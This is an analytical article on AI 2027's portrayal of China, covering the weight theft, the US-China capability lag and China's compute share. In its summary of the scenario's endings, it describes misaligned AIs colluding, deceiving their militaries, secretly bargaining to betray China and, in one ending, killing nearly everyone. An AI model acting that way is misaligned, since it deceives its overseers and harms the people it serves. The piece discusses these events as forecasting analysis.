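# Critiques of AI 2027's account of China and the theft of frontier model weights

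## What AI 2027 says about China

AI 2027 forecasts the near future of AI as a month-by-month story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American company automates its own research during 2027 and by the end of the year has superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. China runs a few months behind, steals one of the company's models and considers going to war. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who have presented the same team's later work to a general audience, millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President JD Vance.

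### The authors and their method

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Romeo Dean specialises in the production and use of AI chips. Those four supplied the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. None of their biographies on the AI 2027 site mentions work on China.

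Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present day, writing what would happen next, and continuing period by period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. Afterwards they added a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises. The AI Futures Project's online edition also credits trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games that simulate a crisis) and feedback from over 100 people.

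According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The games therefore don't test whether such a theft would succeed, but they can inform AI 2027's account of what governments do next. Every run has cyberattacks, some have an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

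AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess and "not a recommendation or exhortation". At the time of writing, 2027 was the single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI in its forecasts, though the median dates were somewhat later. It treats the forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and estimates that events after that could run about five times faster or slower. The better-grounded period includes China's national AI push in mid-2026, but not the theft or anything after it.

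The AI 2027 team recommends a very different course from the one the scenario's characters take. In July 2026 it called for an international deal with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In a newer scenario from the team, AI 2040: Plan A, the two countries strike such a deal, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

### The terms

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Some companies release open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can.

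Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and a country's compute share is the part of the world's AI chip capacity that it controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains that American companies develop the most capable chips and that the US government limits China's supply of them. It does so through US-led export controls, which also cover chip-making equipment. Anthropic is a leading American AI company and argues in *2028* for keeping the American lead, so it has a stake in the matter.

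A follower's lag is the number of months it takes to reach a capability after the leader does. The progress multiplier is AI 2027's measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company gets as much research done in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to better algorithms, which AI 2027 counts as about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more compute, so a multiplier of 10 makes total progress only about five times faster. Companies guard their unpublished methods, known as algorithmic secrets, but many of these are simple enough for a spy to pass on in conversation. The weights of a frontier model fill several terabytes and are much harder to steal.

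AI 2027 uses fictional company names to avoid singling out real companies. The leading American firm is "OpenBrain", and "DeepCent" stands in for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba.

### From the national push to the war plans

AI 2027 begins its account of China in mid-2026, when the country has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from smuggled chips, older imports and domestic chips about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's best by about six months. The General Secretary has long preferred manufacturing and distrusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He begins to nationalise AI research and orders the companies to share what they know. He also founds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant with a giant data centre,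 offices and housing for researchers. Almost half of China's AI compute is now used by a group led by DeepCent, and more than 80% of new chips go to the zone.

Better organisation does not close the gap, because weaker models also slow down China's research. The intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights and expect to get only one chance, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They decide to wait for a better model instead of taking the current one, Agent-1, at the risk that OpenBrain's security will become too strong for them in the meantime.

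In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress, and keeps the model in-house. In February the company shows it to the US government. The Chinese leadership orders the theft of Agent-2's weights, which succeeds because OpenBrain's defences cannot yet stop a determined state. A monitoring system detects the transfer, OpenBrain tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. These do little damage, as by then the CDZ holds 40% of China's AI compute and has cut its outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

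In AI 2027, China is two months behind by August 2027. It has 10% of the world's compute, while OpenBrain has 20% and American companies together have 70%. Because AI is speeding up research, a two-month lag can now represent more progress than a six-month lag did earlier. OpenBrain's multiplier on the speed of algorithmic progress was 10 in June and is 25 in August, so its last two months contain roughly two to four years of progress at the old human pace. DeepCent's multiplier is 10, and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

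Both governments now plan for the worst. The White House considers seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and handing them to OpenBrain, and it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. In Beijing, the doves suggest trying again to steal the weights, while the hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

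As of December 2026, only the mid-2026 steps have come due.

### What happens to China in the two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals other than the ones its makers tried to give it. The team wants to stop using the model. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to do so, and the scenario's two endings follow from that vote.

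In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States could soon bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. During 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, recognises what OpenBrain's superintelligence is doing and makes a pact with it against the humans on both sides. Each AI tells its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The two countries arm, and in 2029 they sign a peace designed by the AIs, which puts a single joint AI in charge of both. In 2030 that AI kills nearly everyone, including the Chinese.

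In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6 to 4 for slowing down. OpenBrain returns to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read, and by December 2027 DeepCent has caught up. The president merges the leading American AI projects, which gives OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so China's engineering talent can no longer make up for its shortage of chips. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator, but they agree on nothing because neither government wants to be seen giving in and neither trusts the technical checks to catch cheating.

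Early in 2028 the president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". The Chinese leadership suspects that its own model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it settles for a quick fix that does not work. In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China to its American counterpart in return for a share of the resources in space. The public version of this bargain is a peace treaty, which both populations welcome. Around 2030 pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the Party's own AI systems sabotage the crackdown. A bloodless coup leads to elections and then to a world government under obvious American control.

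In both endings of AI 2027, China loses and its own AI betrays it. Superintelligent AIs shape the only treaties anyone signs, and by then it is too late for human negotiators to set the terms.

### Why the plot needs a close rival

The argument for continuing with Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind, and a unilateral pause could give China the lead and control over the future. AI Futures Project presents it as one of the scenario's main lessons that an international race leads to cutting corners on safety, and that the theft makes this worse by shortening the American lead.

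American competitors could not play the same part. In July 2027 they have only just approached the capabilities OpenBrain had in January, so the theft has put DeepCent closer to OpenBrain than any of them, even though it has a fraction of American compute. The president also has legal power over American companies that he does not have over DeepCent. In the slowdown ending, he shuts down the five that trail OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which in the scenario gives him power over private companies' data centres.

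Alexander gives the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, speaking only for himself. He compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly: the first country to get it has reason to use it at once, which gives a rival about to come second reason to do something desperate before then. If the United States is on course to win by three months, China may have to choose between giving up and, say, striking American data centres. He applies the same reasoning to the period after superintelligence arrives, describing holding back automation for more than a year or so while China presses ahead as "slow-motion national suicide".

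AI 2027 gives its characters reasons to race besides China. The officials and executives who make the decisions would lose power by slowing down, and in the race ending the misaligned AI keeps pointing to China because this helps it win wider deployment. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts from the observation that several American companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two domestic rivals only one month behind. With competitors that close at home, a company has a reason to hurry even if China is far behind. China still gives the government a reason not to step in.

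### The claims and their critics

The story depends on a chain of claims:

1. Chinese AI trails American AI by months and not by years.
2. Export controls keep chips scarce in China.
3. China's leaders decide that they must win the race to AGI.
4. They pool the country's chips and researchers in one national project.
5. That project works behind closed doors and does not publish its best models.
6. Chinese agencies can steal a frontier model, and the stolen model is worth having.
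7. The theft and the narrow gap push both governments towards force.

In AI 2027, a shortage of chips motivates much of what China does. It is why China pools its compute and why the Party debates an attack on Taiwan, and it is a large part of why China falls far enough behind to need a theft.

Critics who respond to AI 2027 directly disagree with it in different directions. Many think it underrates China. AI Futures Project reported soon after publication that the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained gave China a better chance of matching or overtaking the United States than the scenario does, and that many people shared this doubt. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a friendly response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Larsen once worked, also expects closer competition and a more formidable China. AI Futures Project's reply, *Why America Wins*, argues that the leading American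 company would have a modest advantage in compute even after China pooled its chips.

People who study China, not necessarily in response to AI 2027, raise a different objection to the step about political will. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026, shortly before the scenario has the General Secretary change his mind, that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not AGI. His written evidence, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026), describes a "full-stack approach" that runs from chips to applications. Chan does not address the scenario, but if he is right, the Chinese government lacks a motive for the national push it describes. His view is compatible with the first group's, since Chinese companies could catch up with American ones while their government wanted something else from AI.

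Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, disputes the last step. Such an arms race requires that small differences in capability before the automation of research become huge ones afterwards, and that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. The reviewer doubts both. He also finds the American leaders implausibly reckless, because great powers fear anything that might undermine nuclear deterrence and no committee would be "jubilant" at the prospect, as the committee in the race ending is. The scenario frightens him less as a result, since its bad outcomes depend on leaders acting irresponsibly. He would worry more about a version in which everyone behaved defensibly and things still went wrong.

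## How far behind American AI China is

AI 2027 puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, after the theft. Testers' estimates during 2026 put the best Chinese models about two to eight months behind the best American ones, so six months was a reasonable forecast. However, nearly all of these estimates compared publicly available models, while the scenario depends on models that OpenBrain keeps in-house.

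### Four different gaps

"China is six months behind" can refer to any of four gaps:

- The release lag is the time between an American company releasing a model of a given ability and a Chinese company releasing one that matches it.
- The index gap is the difference in score between the best American and the best Chinese model on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models).
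- The internal lag is the time between American and Chinese companies reaching the same ability in-house, whether or not they release the model.
- The gap in use is how much less work people get out of Chinese models than out of American ones.

These measures can move in different directions. For example, a Chinese company that trains its model for the benchmarks narrows the gap on the index but not the gap in use. An American company that holds back its best model shortens the release lag without losing any of its real lead.

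AI 2027's figure is closest to the internal lag, because a model speeds up its maker's research whether or not outsiders can buy it. The difference hardly matters in 2026, because OpenBrain releases Agent-1 early that year. It becomes important in January 2027, when OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. AI Futures Project also puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it, so if DeepCent trails by six months, it is roughly level with them.

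### Why months mislead

How far behind a two-month lag leaves the follower depends on how much the leader got done in those two months. Multiplying the lag by the leader's average AI 2027 progress multiplier over the period gives the lag in months of ordinary, human-paced research on algorithms.

OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so DeepCent's two-month lag equals between 20 and 50 months of ordinary progress. If the multiplier rose steadily, it would average 17.5 and the lag would equal 35 months. In 2026 the multiplier is between 1.5 and 2, so DeepCent's six-month lag then equals only 9 to 12 months of ordinary progress. Between mid-2026 and August 2027, the lag in calendar time falls by two thirds while the gap in algorithms roughly triples.

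The same arithmetic shows why DeepCent struggles to catch up. Its multiplier in August 2027 is 10, so it needs about three and a half months to do the 35 months of research separating it from OpenBrain's August level.

These figures overstate the gap in one respect because they leave out the half of AI progress that comes from compute. If compute grows at its usual pace, the two-month gap is worth 11 to 26 months of total progress, compared with about 8 or 9 for the six-month gap in 2026. Diminishing returns could shrink the gap further. AI Futures Project gives the example of a multiplier of 100, at which the cost of training a model of fixed ability would halve every few days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into hard limits. A leader that reached those limits would stop pulling away, which would give the follower time to narrow the gap.

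A milder version of the effect is already visible. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step before they answer, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not. A six-month lag means a gap of 7 points at the faster pace and 3 at the slower one.

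### How a score becomes a number of months

Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so researchers have to estimate when American ability passed a given Chinese score. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 describes three ways to do this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The first counts from the release of the American model that scored just above the Chinese one. This makes the lag too short, because American ability had usually, in effect, passed the Chinese score some time before that release. The second counts from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, which makes the lag too long. The third, which scaling01 prefers, fits a smooth line through each country's scores and measures the distance between the lines.

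Using its index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that time was American. The gap in scores widened in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, and neither Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November (145.1) nor DeepSeek-V3.2 in December (144.6) beat it. American scores rose over the same period from 147.4 (xAI's Grok 4) to 154.0 (Google's Gemini 3 Pro).

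The gap was shorter in early 2026. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weights models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May, up from the three months they had reported in October 2025. Their comparison was not specifically of Chinese models, but the leading open models that spring were Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro highest among open models as of 30 April.

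Edwards and Emberson also put the gap at 8 points. At 14 points a year that would be about seven months, almost twice their own figure of four. Both figures can be right, because when a much stronger American model comes out, the gap in points immediately reaches its full size, but the lag for any score the new model was the first to pass starts at zero days. Quoting the gap in months rather than points can therefore make China look closer.

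Percentages are the least useful measure of the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October, but Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) had already reported 2.7% in April, from Stanford's AI Index. The percentage depends heavily on how hard the test is. On a competition mathematics test that the US government ran, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished programming test they scored 44% and 78%.

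### What the US government found

Those two results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, with equal weight for cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then plots ability against release date and fits trend lines to the best models.

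In April, CAISI (2026) used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's. The closest American match was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

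The next Chinese model that CAISI tested, GLM-5.2, did better. The Beijing company Z.ai released it on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, so companies cannot train on its tasks.

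Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, covers only hacking ability and gives no estimate of the overall lag. K3 did better than any earlier open-weights model but fell well short of the American frontier. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. On 41 tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

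### What the public rankings show

Kimi K3 looked much closer on general tests. Within days of its launch, it became the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models build websites, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and the White House adviser David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the race. Kimi K3 also ranked third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported.

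Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after K3 and claimed that it trailed only Claude, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had improved coding and agent abilities. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes a two-month lull that followed, when Chinese companies released only smaller, faster models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns in first place. According to She, Chinese readers began to ask whether their country's models were finished.

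Moonshot ended the lull by releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on a ten-test version of the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. No open-weights model had come so close to the top before.

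These rankings do not show a trend, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index. The best American score fell from 60 in April to 58 in October, although American models improved a great deal in between. Even a single model's score varies. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro at 46 to 47 in December, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

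Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, avoided this problem by using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. For each major open-weights model, he counted the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1, which shook stock markets in January 2025, was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Moonshot had sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights, so counting from the first sale would make the lag about 52 days.

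By 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because no Chinese company had released a better model. Claude Fable 5.2 was by then the leading American model, with 368 points to K3.1 Pro's 337. The lag is shortest on the day of a Chinese release and grows by a day every day until the next one.

### How much people use Chinese models

The gap in use is the hardest of the four to quantify. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in adoption as well as performance, though they were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), writing for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this changed in the summer of 2026. In their view nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent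 tasks that earn Anthropic its money. They also point out that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. That is a sign of demand for open models, but the two figures are months apart, and some of the models on Fireworks may not be Chinese.

Low prices were once the clearest advantage of using Chinese models, but that advantage has shrunk for the strongest ones. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for Kimi K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $0.32 for GLM-5.2 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A company no longer saves much money by choosing the strongest Chinese model, so it needs another reason to choose it.

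### The case that China is further behind

One sceptical objection to AI 2027 is that Chinese companies tune their models to well-known tests, which makes the models look closer to American ones than they are. CAISI does not address the scenario, but its results support this objection. V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and the American models are nearly level on school mathematics competitions and graduate-level science questions, where they all score close to the maximum. The gaps appear on tests that companies have had less chance to train for. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that its makers keep mostly private, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro two months earlier, despite its higher overall score.

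Results on PortBench matter more for AI 2027 than an average over all subjects does. Falling behind is dangerous in the scenario because AI models do the work of research engineers, and PortBench is the CAISI test closest to that work. If the best Chinese models are weakest on PortBench, the lag relevant to the scenario is longer than the published one.

One objection is that CAISI, as a US government agency, has an interest in finding American models ahead. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that, in the DeepSeek evaluation, American models do best on tests that only the US government can run. CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw any results. To rule out a faulty set-up, it also ran V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test. Nobody outside can check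 PortBench, but ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to an independent foundation, gives a similar result. Any bias would have to be in the choice of tests, but CAISI also included mathematics tests on which Chinese models do well, which would be odd if it were trying to make them look bad.

Some evidence also suggests that the gap will widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. EconoTimes reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 did much worse at hacking than on general tests.

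### The case that China is closer

The critics who think AI 2027 underrates China, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote before the 2026 results, which give their view some support. In AI 2027, DeepCent gets within two months of the American frontier only after the state has pooled the country's chips and its spies have stolen Agent-2. K3.1 Pro came within 64 days of the American frontier on Raschka's measure, with no such theft publicly known.

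China also has more strong AI developers than the scenario depicts. CAISI (2025) saw growing depth in Chinese AI when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking. In 2026 the best Chinese model came first from DeepSeek, then from Z.ai, then from Moonshot, so a bad year at any one company would set the country back less than a bad year at DeepCent would in the scenario.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim about the trend, that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each era of language models. They describe three eras, in which companies competed first on scale, then on reasoning and then on agents that carry out long tasks. At the start of each era, an American company jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. If the halving continued, the lag would shrink from months to weeks.

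There are two reasons to be careful with this. Three eras give only two comparisons, and the SemiAnalysis team chose the models and benchmarks for each era partly by judgement. The measure also compares each open model with the first closed model of its era, not with the best closed model available when the open one arrives. Open models could therefore take half as long to match a pioneer while remaining just as far behind the current leader. A catch-up can also be reversed quickly, as when Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in two months. The China scholar Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

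Both cases rest on real evidence, but they mostly concern different gaps. Chinese companies have come close to American ones on release dates and public indexes. They remain further behind on new tests of long, difficult work, which is the kind of work AI 2027 is about.

### Six months, forecast and measured

| Period or release | Chinese model | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | the best at each time | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
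| January to May 2026 | best open-weights models, mostly Chinese | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |

The four figures for the first seven months of 2026 range from about three months to eight, which includes the forecast of six. Part of the spread comes from method. Raschka counts from the American model that scored at or just above the Chinese one, which gives shorter lags, while CAISI uses harder tests and fitted lines, which give longer ones. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2, the only one of the four from June, is exactly six months. The shorter lag in November came from a single model, after the period the forecast covers.

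The forecast was for OpenBrain's best models, though, and public data cannot show how far China is behind those. The lag between internal models equals the lag between releases plus the time American companies hold a finished model before release, minus the time Chinese companies do. If an American company waits four months and a Chinese one waits one month, a release lag of three months means an internal lag of six. Nobody outside the companies knows either waiting time, and both probably vary from model to model. Raschka likewise warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in his figures earlier with private models.

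A comparison limited to models on general sale in spring 2026 would have greatly underestimated the American lead in hacking, but would have been about right on software engineering. That April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. CAISI tested it for comparison with GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn software flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, and 21% for GLM-5.2. On PortBench, a software engineering test, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

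CAISI can test some American models that the public cannot use, but it tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro by running their published weights. That method doesn't work for models that Chinese companies withhold. CAISI may also publish fewer assessments. In an August 2026 letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited public reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing model assessments and asked the Commerce Department to explain the block (Khanna, 2026).

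If events followed AI 2027, public measures of China's lag would become less reliable when they mattered most. Because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, a public ranking in spring 2027 would compare DeepCent with the older Agent-1 family, and China would appear to be catching up whether or not it was.

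## China's share of the world's AI chips

AI 2027 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 12% in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027. Researchers' estimates published in 2026 range from about 5% to 14%, and much of the spread comes from whether they include smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The scenario's forecast of the total therefore holds up well, but its account of where the chips come from holds up poorly. Chinese companies probably get more compute from data centres they rent abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, than from any other source. For most of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the US government to keep Nvidia's best licensed chip out of China.

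### How to count a country's chips

AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. Researchers therefore convert each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of low-precision calculations it can do per second by the figure for the H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A country's compute share is its total H100-equivalents divided by the world's.

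According to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on Epoch AI's import data, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% by performance, because it depends on weaker chips. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their usefulness, because the H20 has fast memory and may be better than an H100 at running a finished model. H100-equivalents are a better guide to a chip's usefulness for training.

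The most detailed count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on China and technology. It adds up four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' public accounts |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Indictments and press investigations |
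| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data-centre projects and tender documents |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations. The analyst gave each unknown quantity a plausible range, then drew random values 200,000 times to get a distribution of totals. The results are sensitive to news. When American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of plotting to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. However, a second ChinaTalk article instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and reached nearly the same total.

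ChinaTalk compares China's total with about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. China's share is 7% if only legal imports and Chinese-made chips count, 9% with smuggled chips, and 14% with rented chips as well. The 90% range for the 14% estimate is 9% to 24%.

Rented chips help Chinese companies now, but Beijing could not ship them to a secure national zone, so 9% is the better comparison for the project in AI 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but there is some evidence that they can. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and quoted an export lawyer who thought the training might have taken place outside China.

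Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen over time. The estimate excludes smuggled and rented chips, and the only Chinese chips it counts are Huawei's. By the same measure, Google alone owned about 25%.

### The argument of *Why America Wins*

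In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expects those shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if smugglers remain as successful as before and Chinese factories expand. The 15% estimate is higher than the scenario's own figures for China, 12% and 10%.

The forecast of a stable gap is based on spending and prices. The team estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without export controls, and cites public reports that they were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies. If American companies spend four times as much and Chinese companies pay 1.6 times as much for each unit of compute, American companies add about 6.4 times as much compute. They already had five times as much, so the gap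 would stay roughly the same or widen a little. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggests that Chinese companies will struggle to spend much more, because the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The United States leads by months rather than years despite its fivefold advantage in chips. The AI 2027 team's explanation is that many companies share the American chips, whereas in the scenario China pools most of its own.

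Many commenters objected that the argument ignores talent. China has about four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering, so perhaps it could make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms. AI Futures Project gives three reasons to doubt this:

- Algorithmic secrets spread quickly between companies and countries, so neither side can get far ahead.
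- The United States is probably ahead on algorithms anyway, and it attracts researchers from all over the world.
- Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so extra researchers add less than one might think.

To support the third reason, the team cites its own model of AI research, in which a workforce a thousand times larger, with every worker as good as the best human researchers, makes progress only 25 times faster. The team argues that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent "barely even registers" on that scale.

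This last step is weaker than it looks. If progress follows a simple power law in which a thousand times the talent gives 25 times the speed, then twice the talent would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent about 1.9 times as fast. Those figures are probably too high, because the AI workers in the model are better than ordinary researchers as well as more numerous. But even a fraction of that gain would matter in a race where the lead is a few months. The argument about leaks better supports the team's conclusion.

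### Huawei and the CloudMatrix objection

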